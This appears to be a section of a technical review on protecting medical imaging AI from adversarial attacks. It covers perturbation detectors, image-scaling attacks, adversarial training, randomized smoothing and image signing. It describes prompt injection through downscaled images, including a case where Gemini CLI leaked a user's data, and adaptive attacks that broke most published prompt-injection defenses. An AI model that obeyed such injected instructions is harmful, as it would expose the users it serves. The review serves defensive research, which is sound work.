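*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) compares what a diffusion model reconstructs at different noise levels. It repeatedly adjusts the image to combine the dependable outline from high noise, which contains little of the perturbation, with the detail preserved at low noise. A version of TARO that also uses a model trained on examples of attacks kept 90.1% accuracy against the slowly varying perturbations from *DiffBreak*, while standard purification kept none.

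Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO against adaptive attacks, including some that followed the whole purification process. This makes their result more convincing than most, but not conclusive. The 90.1% comes from 64 small pictures, averaged over three trials. Another full test, on 128 pictures, gave 87.5% with the attack-trained component and 71.1% without it. The defense also needs tuning for the type of perturbation expected, and it slows the model down. Adaptive tests run by a defense's own inventors have proved too weak before, so a hospital should wait until outsiders have attacked TARO and it has been tested on full-size medical images.

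### Detecting perturbations in radiology

A detector doesn't alter the scan, so it can't erase a nodule. It can only delay the scan or send it to a person. *LatAtk* cites a finding by Ma and colleagues that perturbations to medical images spread far outside the lesion, which made them seem easy to detect. *LatAtk* presents an attack that focuses on the lesion, so detectors can't rely on finding changes elsewhere in the image.

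Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, use a simpler clue. Their detector adds a little random noise to an image and checks how much the model's answer changes. A perturbation is a precise pattern, so noise should disrupt it more than it disrupts the anatomy. If *f*(*x*) is the model's score for disease and *η* is the noise, the detector flags an image when:

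$$|f(x+\eta) - f(x)| > 2\sigma$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of such changes on clean images. Suppose *σ* is 0.04, so the threshold is 0.08. A genuine X-ray whose score moves from 0.90 to 0.87 passes, but a perturbed one whose score jumps from 0.30 to 0.80 is flagged. The jump also suggests that the model's answer was "diseased" before the image was perturbed. The detector applies random noise eight times and uses the median, in case one noise pattern has an unusual effect.

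The researchers tested the detector with three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. On average, it detected 94.8% of perturbed images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. These averages exclude images on which the attack failed. In one chest X-ray test that included them, the detection rate was 86.1%. Missing a failed attack does less harm, because the perturbation doesn't change the network's answer. False alarms matter more, because if 10 of 10,000 scans were perturbed, the detector would catch about 9 and also flag about 300 clean ones.

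A bigger problem is that the researchers' attacks stopped as soon as the model changed its answer. This leaves an image only just on the wrong side of the line between "healthy" and "diseased", so a little noise can easily push it back. An attacker who kept going until the model was very confident in the wrong answer would probably produce an image much less sensitive to noise.

*Secure yet fragile*, a study of medical vision-language models, uses the opposite clue. Its defense flags images whose internal description in the model changes unusually little when someone adds noise, because strong attacks tend to produce this false stability. The two defenses measure different things in different models, but together they suggest that an attacker can influence which clue appears. A hospital that flagged both unusually large and unusually small changes would leave the attacker a narrower range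 to aim for, but would also raise more false alarms.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their detector, but they don't report trying. The claim is doubtful. A standard attack on defenses that use randomness is to compute a perturbation that works on average over many random draws, and Levy and colleagues' results give good reason to expect that this would succeed at least partly. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection*, the 2025 work on compressed pictures, tests its detector against five well-known attacks, none of them designed to evade it.

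Such a detector may still be worth running, because it takes little compute and could catch an attacker who uses standard tools. The hospital should record a flag as a reason for a radiologist to review the scan sooner, but it shouldn't assume an unflagged scan is safe.

### When resizing changes the picture

Preparing an image for a model can itself create a weakness. Suppose software shrinks an X-ray from 2,048 pixels across to 256, so that each pixel in the small image stands for an 8 × 8 block in the large one. Some common resizing methods read only a few of the 64 pixels in each block.

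An attacker can alter just the pixels that the software reads when it resizes an image. The changes are too sparse for a person to notice at full size, but they make up the whole picture after resizing, so the model may receive an image unrelated to the one on the radiologist's screen. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the final size, not the model. Even a perfectly robust model would not prevent this, because it would correctly classify the substituted image. The same attack can hide altered images in a training dataset from the people who check it.

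In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits successfully attacked commercial AI systems with images containing instructions that appeared only after the system shrank the image. One of these systems, Google's Gemini CLI, sent a user's private data to the researchers. A hospital agent that reads uploaded pictures could have the same weakness.

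The best remedy is a resizing method that uses every pixel, such as area scaling, which averages each block of pixels. If an attacker changes one pixel in a 64-pixel block by 128 gray levels, area scaling reduces the change to 2 levels, while a method that reads only that pixel passes on the full change. To change the resized image much, the attacker would have to alter so much of the original that people could see it. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) calls such defenses trivial for anyone who knows about the threat.

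Area scaling, like smoothing, can hide small clinical findings. A calcium deposit one pixel wide that is 64 levels brighter than its surroundings would be only 1 level brighter in the scaled-down image. Where findings that small matter, the hospital needs a model that processes the image at full size or in sections.

Software can also check for this kind of manipulation by enlarging the reduced image and comparing it with the original, as *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes. The enlarged copy should be blurrier but show the same anatomy. According to Open Source For You's *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher, Open Source Tool Exposing Data-Theft Prompts*, Trail of Bits also recommends limiting upload size, showing users the reduced image, and asking for confirmation before an AI system takes a sensitive action.

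For a clinical model, the viewer should let the radiologist compare the full scan with the exact image the model received after windowing, masking and resizing. A radiologist would notice at once if the small image showed a different chest, but would still not see an ordinary perturbation. An attacker who knows the model can also compute a perturbation that survives pixel averaging.

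## Training the model to withstand manipulation

Filters and detectors leave the model unchanged, and an attacker who knows about them can often get past both. Developers can also change the model itself through adversarial training, in which the model is trained on perturbed images labeled with the correct answers. This usually holds up better than filtering under strong attacks, but it tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary images.

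### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, also called weights, to make the average error on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training does this for the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within a size limit. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, give the goal as:

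$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct diagnosis, *D* is the population of images and diagnoses that the training data represent, and 𝔼 is the average over that population. The model *f* has weights *θ*, shown as its subscript, and the loss *L* grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation *δ* has size ‖*δ*‖, which can be at most *ε*. The attacker chooses *δ* to maximize the loss, as shown inside the brackets, and the developer chooses *θ* to minimize the average of that maximum.

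The small *p* indicates how to measure the size of a change to the image. With *p* = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of 4/255 lets each pixel change by up to 4 of the 255 steps between black and white. With *p* = 2, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

Suppose a training image is a chest X-ray with pneumonia, and the model gives pneumonia a probability of 92%. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which is 0.08 here. The software calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, and moves every pixel one gray level in that direction. It does this seven times but keeps every pixel within 4 levels of its original value. A pixel that started at 120 might finish at 124, and its neighbor at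 116. The model now gives pneumonia a probability of only 30%, which raises the loss to 1.20.

The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. The probability might rise to 34%, which would lower the loss to 1.08. The next time the software uses this X-ray, it computes a new perturbation against the updated weights, because a network trained on a fixed set of perturbations may learn to resist only those.

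Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a harmful perturbation to train the model on. Seven search steps and one weight update take about eight times as much computation as an ordinary training step. PGD also finds only an approximate maximum of the model's loss, so a stronger attack may find a perturbation that the training missed.

### What the size limit leaves out

The limit of 4 gray levels excludes many manipulations that matter in practice. A printed label or a forged nodule changes a few pixels by far more than 4 levels. Tilting the camera changes almost every pixel. Brightening the whole picture by 10 levels also exceeds the limit, though a radiologist might hardly notice. A model that performs well within the limit may still fail on any of these.

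A limit can also be too high. In a lung window that maps 1,500 HU to the gray scale, 4 gray levels correspond to about 24 HU. Some real lesions differ from surrounding tissue by no more than that, so a model trained to ignore changes of this size might learn to ignore those lesions too. Developers who copy a limit from research on everyday photographs should compare it with the faintest finding the model must detect.

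### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training gives no proof that a better attack will fail. Randomized smoothing does, for perturbations below a certain size. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer can't change as long as the perturbation's size, measured with *p* = 2, is less than:

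$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The noise has strength *σ*, its standard deviation. On noisy copies, the most common answer has probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up *p*<sub>B</sub>. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, for example 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.1 into −1.28.

Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.25, and the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "pneumonia" and 10% as "healthy". Then *R* is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32. The guarantee covers a change of about 82 gray levels if the attacker alters only one pixel. If the change is spread evenly over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the guarantee covers only about a third of a gray level per pixel, much less than the limits in most adversarial training.

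Adding more noise doesn't necessarily help. If the developer doubles *σ* to 0.5 and the model answers "pneumonia" on only 75% of the copies, *R* rises only to 0.34. Noise also hides small findings, so the model has to learn to work with noisy images. In practice, the software estimates the probabilities from hundreds or thousands of copies, which takes time, and it uses cautious values, which makes *R* smaller. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories.

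The guarantee also applies to wrong answers. If the model misses a cancer on nearly every noisy copy, the formula certifies that a small perturbation won't change that mistake.

### The best results on everyday pictures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones to measure how much accuracy the robust models lose. The table gives the most robust model on each test. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories instead of 10. The last column gives the average accuracy loss across all the robust models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary model of exactly the same design.

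| Test and size limit | Clean images | Under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, clean images | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, size 0.5 with *p* = 2 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, each pixel 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

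An ordinary network usually gets almost nothing right under such attacks, so these are large improvements. But the best ImageNet model still gets more than a third of the attacked pictures wrong. It also makes more than twice as many mistakes on clean pictures as the best ordinary model, although part of that difference may come from the models' different designs.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. AutoAttack also tests every model the same way, and an attack designed for a specific model could lower its score further.

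### Why medical models lose accuracy

Ordinary networks seem to use faint patterns that help with diagnosis but that people can't see and attackers can easily reverse. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five collections of small medical images. The researchers perturbed each training image until a network gave a randomly chosen wrong answer, then relabeled the image with that answer. To a person, the new training set looked mislabeled, because only the faint patterns matched the new labels.

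A new network trained on this set still classified normal, correctly labeled images well. It scored 59% on microscope images of colon tissue, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The faint patterns therefore carry real diagnostic information, which a model loses when it learns to ignore them.

In tests by Mouton and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images by between 2 and 12 points. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on colon images and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the adversarially trained models scored between 57% and 74%, while the ordinary ones scored almost zero. The images were only 32 × 32 pixels, so the loss of accuracy on full-size scans could be quite different.

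### Other medical results

Some studies have found that adversarial training causes almost no loss of performance on a model's normal task. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) tested a network that detects faint cylinders in CT images of a plastic test object. An attack that searches for the smallest effective perturbation succeeded almost half the time. After adversarial training with fresh perturbations, it succeeded 7% of the time, or 13% when the training also covered the cylinder's position. The network performed as well as before on its normal task, though finding a cylinder in uniform plastic is much simpler than finding a tumor in a patient.

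Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean lung ultrasound images but not on clean chest X-rays. They tested the models only against PGD, the attack they had also used in training, so robustness to other attacks is uncertain.

*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports a 12% drop in performance on clean skin images, reduced to 3% when adversarial training was combined with filters such as JPEG compression. This evidence is weak because the paper gives no result tables, and the attack described in its methods corrupts training data instead of the images a finished model reads.

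For vision-language models, the best medical figures come from *SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025), which used about 89,000 pairs of medical images and questions, covering eight kinds of image. Training first teaches the model to imitate expert answers, then rewards it for sound reasoning. Both stages use images perturbed to make the model do worse. Under PGD, models with ordinary training fell from about 95% accuracy to about 25%, whereas SafeMed-R1 scored 84.45%. On clean images, accuracy fell from 95.43% to 92.77%. SafeMed-R1 also uses randomized smoothing when it answers. As in the ultrasound study, the main result comes from the same kind of attack used in training.

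Developers of general vision-language models have made similar progress, often by retraining only the part that processes images. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports average accuracy under attack about 12 points higher than that of earlier methods that train on category labels when perturbations are limited to 2/255, and about 6.5 points higher at 4/255. The original model, without adversarial training, was still the most accurate on clean images.

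A hospital can estimate whether the trade is worthwhile. If adversarial training costs *c* points on clean images and gains *g* points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked images exceeds:

$$q = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

For SafeMed-R1, *c* is 2.66 and *g* is about 59, so the break-even share is about 4%. For the colon images, it is 14% to 18%. Perturbed scans are almost certainly far rarer than that in any hospital. However, the formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but an attacker would choose the scans where an error does the most damage. Training might therefore make sense for an insurer's fraud check but not for a hospital's screening program.

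### Chest X-rays redrawn by an image generator

In their August 2026 study, Pal and colleagues tested an attack that uses a diffusion model to redraw X-rays, without keeping the changes within the usual size limits. A text description steers the diffusion model, and software adjusts the description until the classifier makes a mistake, without changing either model. After smoothing and JPEG compression had hardly helped, the team tried adversarial training. They retrained a classifier on a mixture of original and adversarial X-rays with the correct labels.

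The attack targeted three networks on two tasks, detecting only atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung) and detecting many diseases at once. For atelectasis, it reduced the networks' AUROC from 0.793 to 0.389, from 0.756 to 0.565, and from 0.678 to 0.403. A score below 0.5 means the network tends to rank healthy lungs as more suspicious than diseased ones. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images, a much higher share than in the multi-disease task.

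In one example, the attack changed the classifier's answer from fluid around the lung to emphysema. In others, the classifier reported disease in X-rays labeled as normal.

The table shows the AUROC of one network in the multi-disease task. Before retraining, the network scored 0.799 on the original images. The FGSM attack changes every pixel in a single step, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

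| Attack | No defense | Trained with 50% adversarial images | Trained with 75% adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.523 | 0.568 | 0.581 |
| PGD | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.599 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.508 | 0.575 | 0.599 |
| Redrawn by diffusion model | 0.444 | 0.494 | 0.536 |

Training with 75% adversarial images worked better than any filter but recovered only about a quarter of the performance lost to the redrawing attack. The network still did little better than guessing on the redrawn images. The training recovered about a third of the performance lost to the Carlini–Wagner and PGD attacks.

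Pal and colleagues don't report how the retrained network performed on clean images, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown. They also don't describe computing new attacks against the retrained network, which could lower the figures in the last two columns. On the other hand, they kept the successful adversarial images for evaluation, so the attack may look stronger than it would on an average X-ray. Only one clinician judged the images, so it is hard to know how often the redrawing changed the visible disease.

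These results are consistent with the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, which says adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance.

### CoDA: misleading models with routine processing

An attacker can also mislead a model with changes that look like ordinary image processing. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) combined three kinds: gentle shading like that caused by uneven acquisition, changes to the brightness and contrast settings used for display, and shrinking and compression like that export software might apply. For each image, the attack software searched for the combination and settings that most damaged the model's answer.

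To keep the images plausible, Chen and colleagues limited the changes with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. The whole image and the body region each had to score at least 0.90, or 0.80 in a looser version. SSIM is a rough substitute for a radiologist's judgment, since an image can score well even if a small finding has become harder to see.

The team tested four models that match images with written descriptions and had no additional training for these tasks. Each model classified 200 brain MRI images, 200 chest X-rays and 200 abdominal CT images as showing disease or not, and half of the images showed disease. The table shows accuracy before and after the strongest version of the attack.

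| Model | Brain MRI | Chest X-ray | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMed-CLIP | 81.5% → 44.0% | 64.0% → 24.5% | 57.5% → 22.0% |
| UniMed-CLIP | 65.0% → 44.0% | 58.5% → 42.5% | 54.0% → 8.5% |
| BMC-CLIP | 78.5% → 57.0% | 50.5% → 32.5% | 54.0% → 40.0% |
| Rad-CLIP | 93.0% → 50.5% | 85.5% → 28.0% | 50.0% → 30.0% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so several of these models were nearly useless even on clean images, especially for CT. The results for Rad-CLIP on MRI and X-rays are more informative because the model worked well on clean images.

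On chest X-rays, BioMed-CLIP's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.0% with shading alone, 60.5% with shrinking and compression alone, 33.0% with changed display settings alone, and 24.5% with the full attack. Chen and colleagues conclude that combined changes do more damage than single ones. This result partly follows from the test's design, because the full attack picks the most harmful of seven options for each image, three of which are single changes.

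The software also had the correct diagnosis and could check the model's scores after every attempt. Random differences between hospitals would do less harm, but an intruder with access to the model and enough time could come close to these conditions.

### Repairing the model after the attack

Chen and colleagues also tried a repair that leaves the original network unchanged. The team inserted a small trainable layer that adjusts the numbers with which the model describes each patch of a picture. They trained it on clean images with three aims:

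- The model should still give the correct diagnosis.
- Its answer should stay nearly the same when software makes mild changes to the image.
- Patches that look alike to a "teacher" model should also look alike to the repaired one.

For each kind of image, the team chose a teacher model that had been more robust to attack. For X-rays, they used UniMed-CLIP to train Rad-CLIP, although UniMed-CLIP was much less accurate on clean X-rays.

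The repair improved accuracy on the attacked images, and the version with a teacher improved it more, but accuracy remained clearly below that on clean images, especially for X-rays and CT. The team tested the repaired models only on stored attack images computed for the original models. Several medical defenses did well in similar tests but failed when Levy and colleagues designed attacks specifically for them, so this repair might also fail against a new attack.

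### Why permitted edits need fixed settings

CoDA is a problem for systems that track provenance because they may permit the kinds of changes it uses. Suppose a hospital's rule lets a gateway resize a scan, compress it and adjust its display window. An intruder who controls the gateway can choose harmful settings for all three. A gateway signature, a content credential and even a zero-knowledge proof would still pass, because the rule permits the changes.

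The hospital can prevent most of this by permitting exact settings instead of general types of edit. For a chest CT, the rule could specify one lung window, one image size, one resizing method and no lossy compression. An intruder would then have no settings to choose, and a second machine could reproduce the output exactly. The rule should never permit shading, because no routine export step needs to add it.

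Scans from other hospitals may arrive with different settings already applied, so the model still has to tolerate a range of ordinary processing. Its developers can use a search like CoDA's to find the settings within that range that cause the most errors.

### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can also train language and vision-language models to resist prompt injection. They create examples in which a document contains an injected command, and reward the model for answering the user's request instead of obeying the command. They usually also mark which text comes from the user and which comes from the document. This training resembles adversarial training on images, but the attacker searches over sentences instead of pixel changes. Sentences have no natural size limit, so training can cover only a tiny share of the possible attacks.

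*SecAlign* (2024), which introduced a method of this kind, reported attack success rates below 10%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested new attacks against twelve published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. Some of the defenses relied on training. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers for most of them had reported rates near zero.

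Newer models may do better, and a fraudster who can send a hospital only one letter has far fewer chances than a researcher who can revise an attack many times. Training a model to ignore injected instructions is still worthwhile, but it isn't a good enough reason for a hospital to give an agent dangerous permissions.

Medical documents make this training harder because some contain legitimate requests. A referral letter might say "please exclude a fracture", and a useful model should look for one, but it should not obey a sentence in the same letter telling it to report normal bones. For images, the training examples need to include writing in the picture, and the model must still read side markers and scales.

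A model that ignores every injected instruction can still rely on a false label such as "benign". Developers could train it to give the image more weight than such labels, but sometimes the label is right and the image is unclear.

### Tilted cameras, unfamiliar scanners and forged lesions

Only the model can handle a genuine photograph of a mole taken at a misleading angle. Developers can train the model on photographs taken from many angles and in different lighting. They can also have it request another photograph when its answer depends too much on the angle.

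Ordinary variation between scanners and hospitals is much more common than any attack, and it can also cause large errors. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested medical and general models on many kinds of altered image. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older general model, answered 67.0% of questions correctly on clean medical images, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 points on altered ones. GPT-4o-mini and the medical models lost less than 8 points on the same task. But MedGemma 1.5's score fell from 69.2% to 29.0% when it had to locate a finding in the image.

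Adversarial training sometimes helps with ordinary variation too. Mouton and colleagues tested models on images with added noise, blur, compression or changed contrast, and the adversarially trained models did better than ordinary ones in four of the five collections. For retinal scans, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. But Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that adversarial training alone left their X-ray classifier sensitive to changes in contrast, and they got better results by also training on images with altered contrast and rewarding the model for consistent answers. Developers should therefore train on the variations they expect rather than rely on adversarial training to cover them.

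The model is also the last safeguard against errors that occur before the scanner signs the file, such as patient movement or the wrong scan protocol. A well-trained model might read a slightly blurred scan correctly and reject a badly blurred one. It usually can't detect a wrong name on a good scan unless it can compare the anatomy with earlier scans under that name.

Robustness cannot protect a model against a forged lesion, because the model correctly identifies what the image shows. Adversarial training might even make this deception slightly easier, since it teaches the model to rely on anatomy that people can see, which a good forger makes look realistic.

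## Deciding which layer carries which burden

A radiology department doesn't have the resources to put equal effort into signatures, sanitization and a robust model, and researchers disagree about which should come first. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different images in mind. A scan that never leaves the hospital needs a different defense from one that arrives on a disc.

### The case for securing the network and signing images

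Levy and colleagues hold that defenders of a model start at a disadvantage against an adaptive attacker, because the attacker can compute how the model responds to each pixel. They call answering with more machine learning "fighting fire with fire". They argue that hospitals are better placed than defenders in malware detection or face recognition, where the attacker usually supplies the input. The PACS is a closed system, so encrypted traffic and regular updates can keep attackers away from the images. It also handles each image from creation to analysis, so the hospital can sign the image at the start and verify it at the end.

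Finlayson and Kohane reached a similar view in 2018. They distinguished algorithmic defenses, which change the model, from infrastructural ones, which make images harder to alter or tampering easier to confirm. They expected no general algorithmic fix soon, so they recommended infrastructural defenses wherever someone could profit from the model's answer. They suggested, for example, having a third party process the raw images so that neither the doctor who bills for a procedure nor the insurer who pays for it could alter them. Insurers have a motive too, since making mild eye disease look healthy would save them the cost of surgery.

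Their paper also contains some of the best objections to this view. Hospitals had no shared way to authenticate each other's data, and verifying images at every step would be very expensive. An attacker can also act before the camera records anything. Finlayson and Kohane computed adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that mislead a model when placed on almost any image. The patches reduced the accuracy of three classifiers to below 1% with access to the model and below 10% without it. An eye doctor could attach such a patch to the camera lens, and a signature made at capture would then cover the patch.

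The system is also less closed in practice than intended. *Information Hiding in the DICOM Message Service and Upper Layer Service* cites a count of 842 PACS servers that anyone could reach through a web page. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a zero-trust approach, in which the hospital assumes that any device on its network might be infected. Signatures look better than network security under that assumption, because they still reveal changes after an intruder gets in.

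The argument for signing scans made in the hospital is strong, but signatures offer little help with unsigned images from other hospitals.

### The case for a robust model

In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) review more than 82 studies of models that have to work on images from unfamiliar hospitals, scanners or patient groups. They focus on ordinary variation rather than attacks. For example, a pneumonia model may learn to rely on marks from one imaging device and then fail at a hospital that uses another. Signatures can't solve this problem, because the unfamiliar scan is genuine. The reviewers favor training models on cause-and-effect relationships that should be the same everywhere, such as the link between a disease and its biological signs. However, they concede that researchers have largely not verified whether current networks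 learn causes or only stable correlations.

Other researchers see the model as a defense against deliberate attacks too. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers on microscope images of kidney cancer. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, while vision transformers divide it into patches and learn how the patches relate. Changing each pixel by at most 0.4 gray levels reduced the convolutional network's AUROC from 0.960 to 0.429, but reduced the transformer's only from 0.958 to 0.827. The researchers concluded that pathology should adopt transformers for their "inherent protection".

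Robustness may also reduce accuracy less than critics fear. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, robust X-ray models lost almost no performance on ordinary images. This required a large training set and separate normalization, meaning the network rescaled its internal values differently for ordinary and perturbed images. The models also worked well on 22,433 X-rays from another institution. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, also name robust training as a priority, along with safeguards throughout a model's life.

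More recent work weakens the case that a network's design can protect it. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 900 images and about 13 minutes to compute a single noise pattern that they could add to any tissue image. The pattern reduced the accuracy of the vision transformer they had computed it on from 97.4% to 12.3%. It also worked on six other vision transformers, reducing the accuracy of one from 97.2% to 25.5%.

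The two pathology results are compatible. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 20 gray levels, about 50 times the limit in the kidney experiment. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues raised their limit to about 25 gray levels, AutoAttack succeeded on about 55% of images with either design. The transformer therefore helps against extremely faint perturbations, but an attacker can use stronger ones, and no design would help against a forged lesion.

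### The case for detectors or several layers

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska propose adding a detector to a finished model, which they consider well suited to medical regulation because it needs no retraining. They write that such methods would let medicine rely on neural networks "without fear of data falsification by adversarial attacks". This is too optimistic, because even if they are right that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their detector, it detects only perturbations, and a well-made forgery might contain none.

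Akbasli and colleagues found that defensive prompts gave too little protection against hidden text, so they call for several safeguards together: software that treats text in an image as untrusted, provenance controls, and mandatory human review. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) outlines a similar system for X-rays, in which the model uses a verified knowledge base, a second algorithm checks its conclusions, and a physician makes the decision. It also has developers add methods with mathematical guarantees where they can.

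Combining layers is the most convincing approach, but a department still has to decide what each layer is for. A radiologist can overrule a model misled by a false label but would probably miss a good forgery, since the three readers in the CT-GAN trial were wrong about 89 of 90 added cancers.

An extra layer of defense can also make a model perform worse. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) compared defenses for a model that detects COVID-19 in chest images. The model scored 61.3% with no defense and 34.7% with smoothing, apparently because smoothing removed texture that the model needed but left the perturbation effective. Wang and colleagues tested robustness tokens, extra trained components meant to stabilize a model. Under attack, one model's accuracy fell from 48.7% without the tokens to 10.0% with them.

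### Two questions for assigning each manipulation

For each manipulation, the department can ask whether the change happens after signing, and whether a careful radiologist looking at the altered image would still reach the right conclusion about the patient.

Verifying a signature reveals any change made to the data after signing, however skillful. If the change was made earlier, or nobody signed the file, the department has to judge the content. Sanitization, a robust model or a person can work from the image if it still shows the truth, as when an instruction is printed beside a healthy lung but the lung remains visible. If the image shows something false, the department needs information from outside the file, such as an earlier scan or a copy from the hospital that made the image.

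| Manipulation | After signing? | Still shows the truth? | Layer that should carry it | Backup | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels perturbed in the archive | Yes | Yes | Signature check | Robust model, then radiologist | Perturbed scans signed with a stolen key |
| Lesion added or removed in the archive | Yes | No | Signature check | Scanner's own copy, or earlier scans | Forgeries signed with a stolen key |
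| Slices deleted from the archive | Yes | No | Signed list of the study's images | Check of slice positions | Studies with no signed list, cut at either end |
| Header changed in the archive | Yes | Pixels yes, header no | Signature that covers the field | Appointment record, or values recomputed from the pixels | Unsigned fields that nothing else can confirm |
| Harmful edit by a gateway | After the scanner's signature, before the gateway's | Depends on the edit | Fixed settings, with a sample repeated on a second machine | Robust model | Altered scans outside the sample |
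| Label or instruction in the picture | No | Yes | Sanitization | Limited permissions, then radiologist | Writing that the software doesn't find |
| Misleading camera angle or patch on the lens | No | Yes | Robust model | A second photograph, or a person who looks at the first | Angles and patterns unlike those in training |
| Wrong patient scanned | No | Only about someone else | Identity check at the scanner | Comparison with earlier scans | Patients with no earlier scans |
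| Forgery by malware on the scanner | No | No | Security of the scanner | Repeat examination on another machine | Forgeries that nobody has reason to doubt |
| Unsigned forgery from outside | No signature | No | Copy from the hospital named as the source | Screening software | Scans whose source doesn't answer |

Finlayson and Kohane suggest using software to check whether a new image matches the patient's older ones, or whether the same body has already appeared under another name. This could work because X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. It could catch a swapped patient, but not a nodule forged in the patient's own lungs.

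An unsigned scan gets none of the protections listed in the first four rows. Someone may have perturbed it in another hospital's archive years ago, and the receiving department can't tell. Each additional hospital that signs its scans therefore makes the department's work easier.

### A department with 100,000 studies a year

Suppose a department reads 100,000 studies a year. Its own scanners sign 70,000, and 30,000 arrive unsigned from outside. These numbers are illustrative, and so is the assumption that 0.1% of signatures fail, mostly because of software faults. The two screening rates come from the chest X-ray test by Shahriyar and colleagues. The calculation applies them to all outside studies and treats those studies as genuine, since fakes are probably too few to affect the totals. The last column assumes staff spend ten minutes on each held study.

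| Check | Studies checked | Share held | Studies held per year | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 70,000 | 0.1% | 70 | 12 hours |
| Screening, familiar source | 30,000 | 4.8% | 1,440 | 240 hours |
| Screening, unfamiliar source | 30,000 | 59.4% | 17,820 | 2,970 hours |

The department could manage 1,440 holds, about four a day. At 17,820, it would hold most of its outside studies, and staff would soon ignore the warnings. The higher figure may be closer to what happens at first, because all of these images come from other hospitals. If a few hospitals send most of the images, the department can calibrate the classifier separately for each hospital. It could also choose the stricter threshold, which has a 1.1% false-alarm rate on familiar images. At that rate, the holds would fall to 330, but the classifier would miss more fakes.

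Also screening the signed studies would add 3,360 holds at the 4.8% rate. The department would gain little, because a valid signature is much better evidence of origin than a classifier's score. If another hospital started signing 10,000 of the outside studies, the department could expect signature checks to hold 10 of them, instead of the 480 that screening would have held.

The 0.1% failure rate is the least certain figure in the example. If routine processing broke 2% of signatures, verification would hold 1,400 studies, almost as many as screening would hold at its lower rate. The department should therefore record failures for a few months without acting on them, then fix the software that causes most of them before enforcing the rule.

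### Verify, then sanitize, then sign

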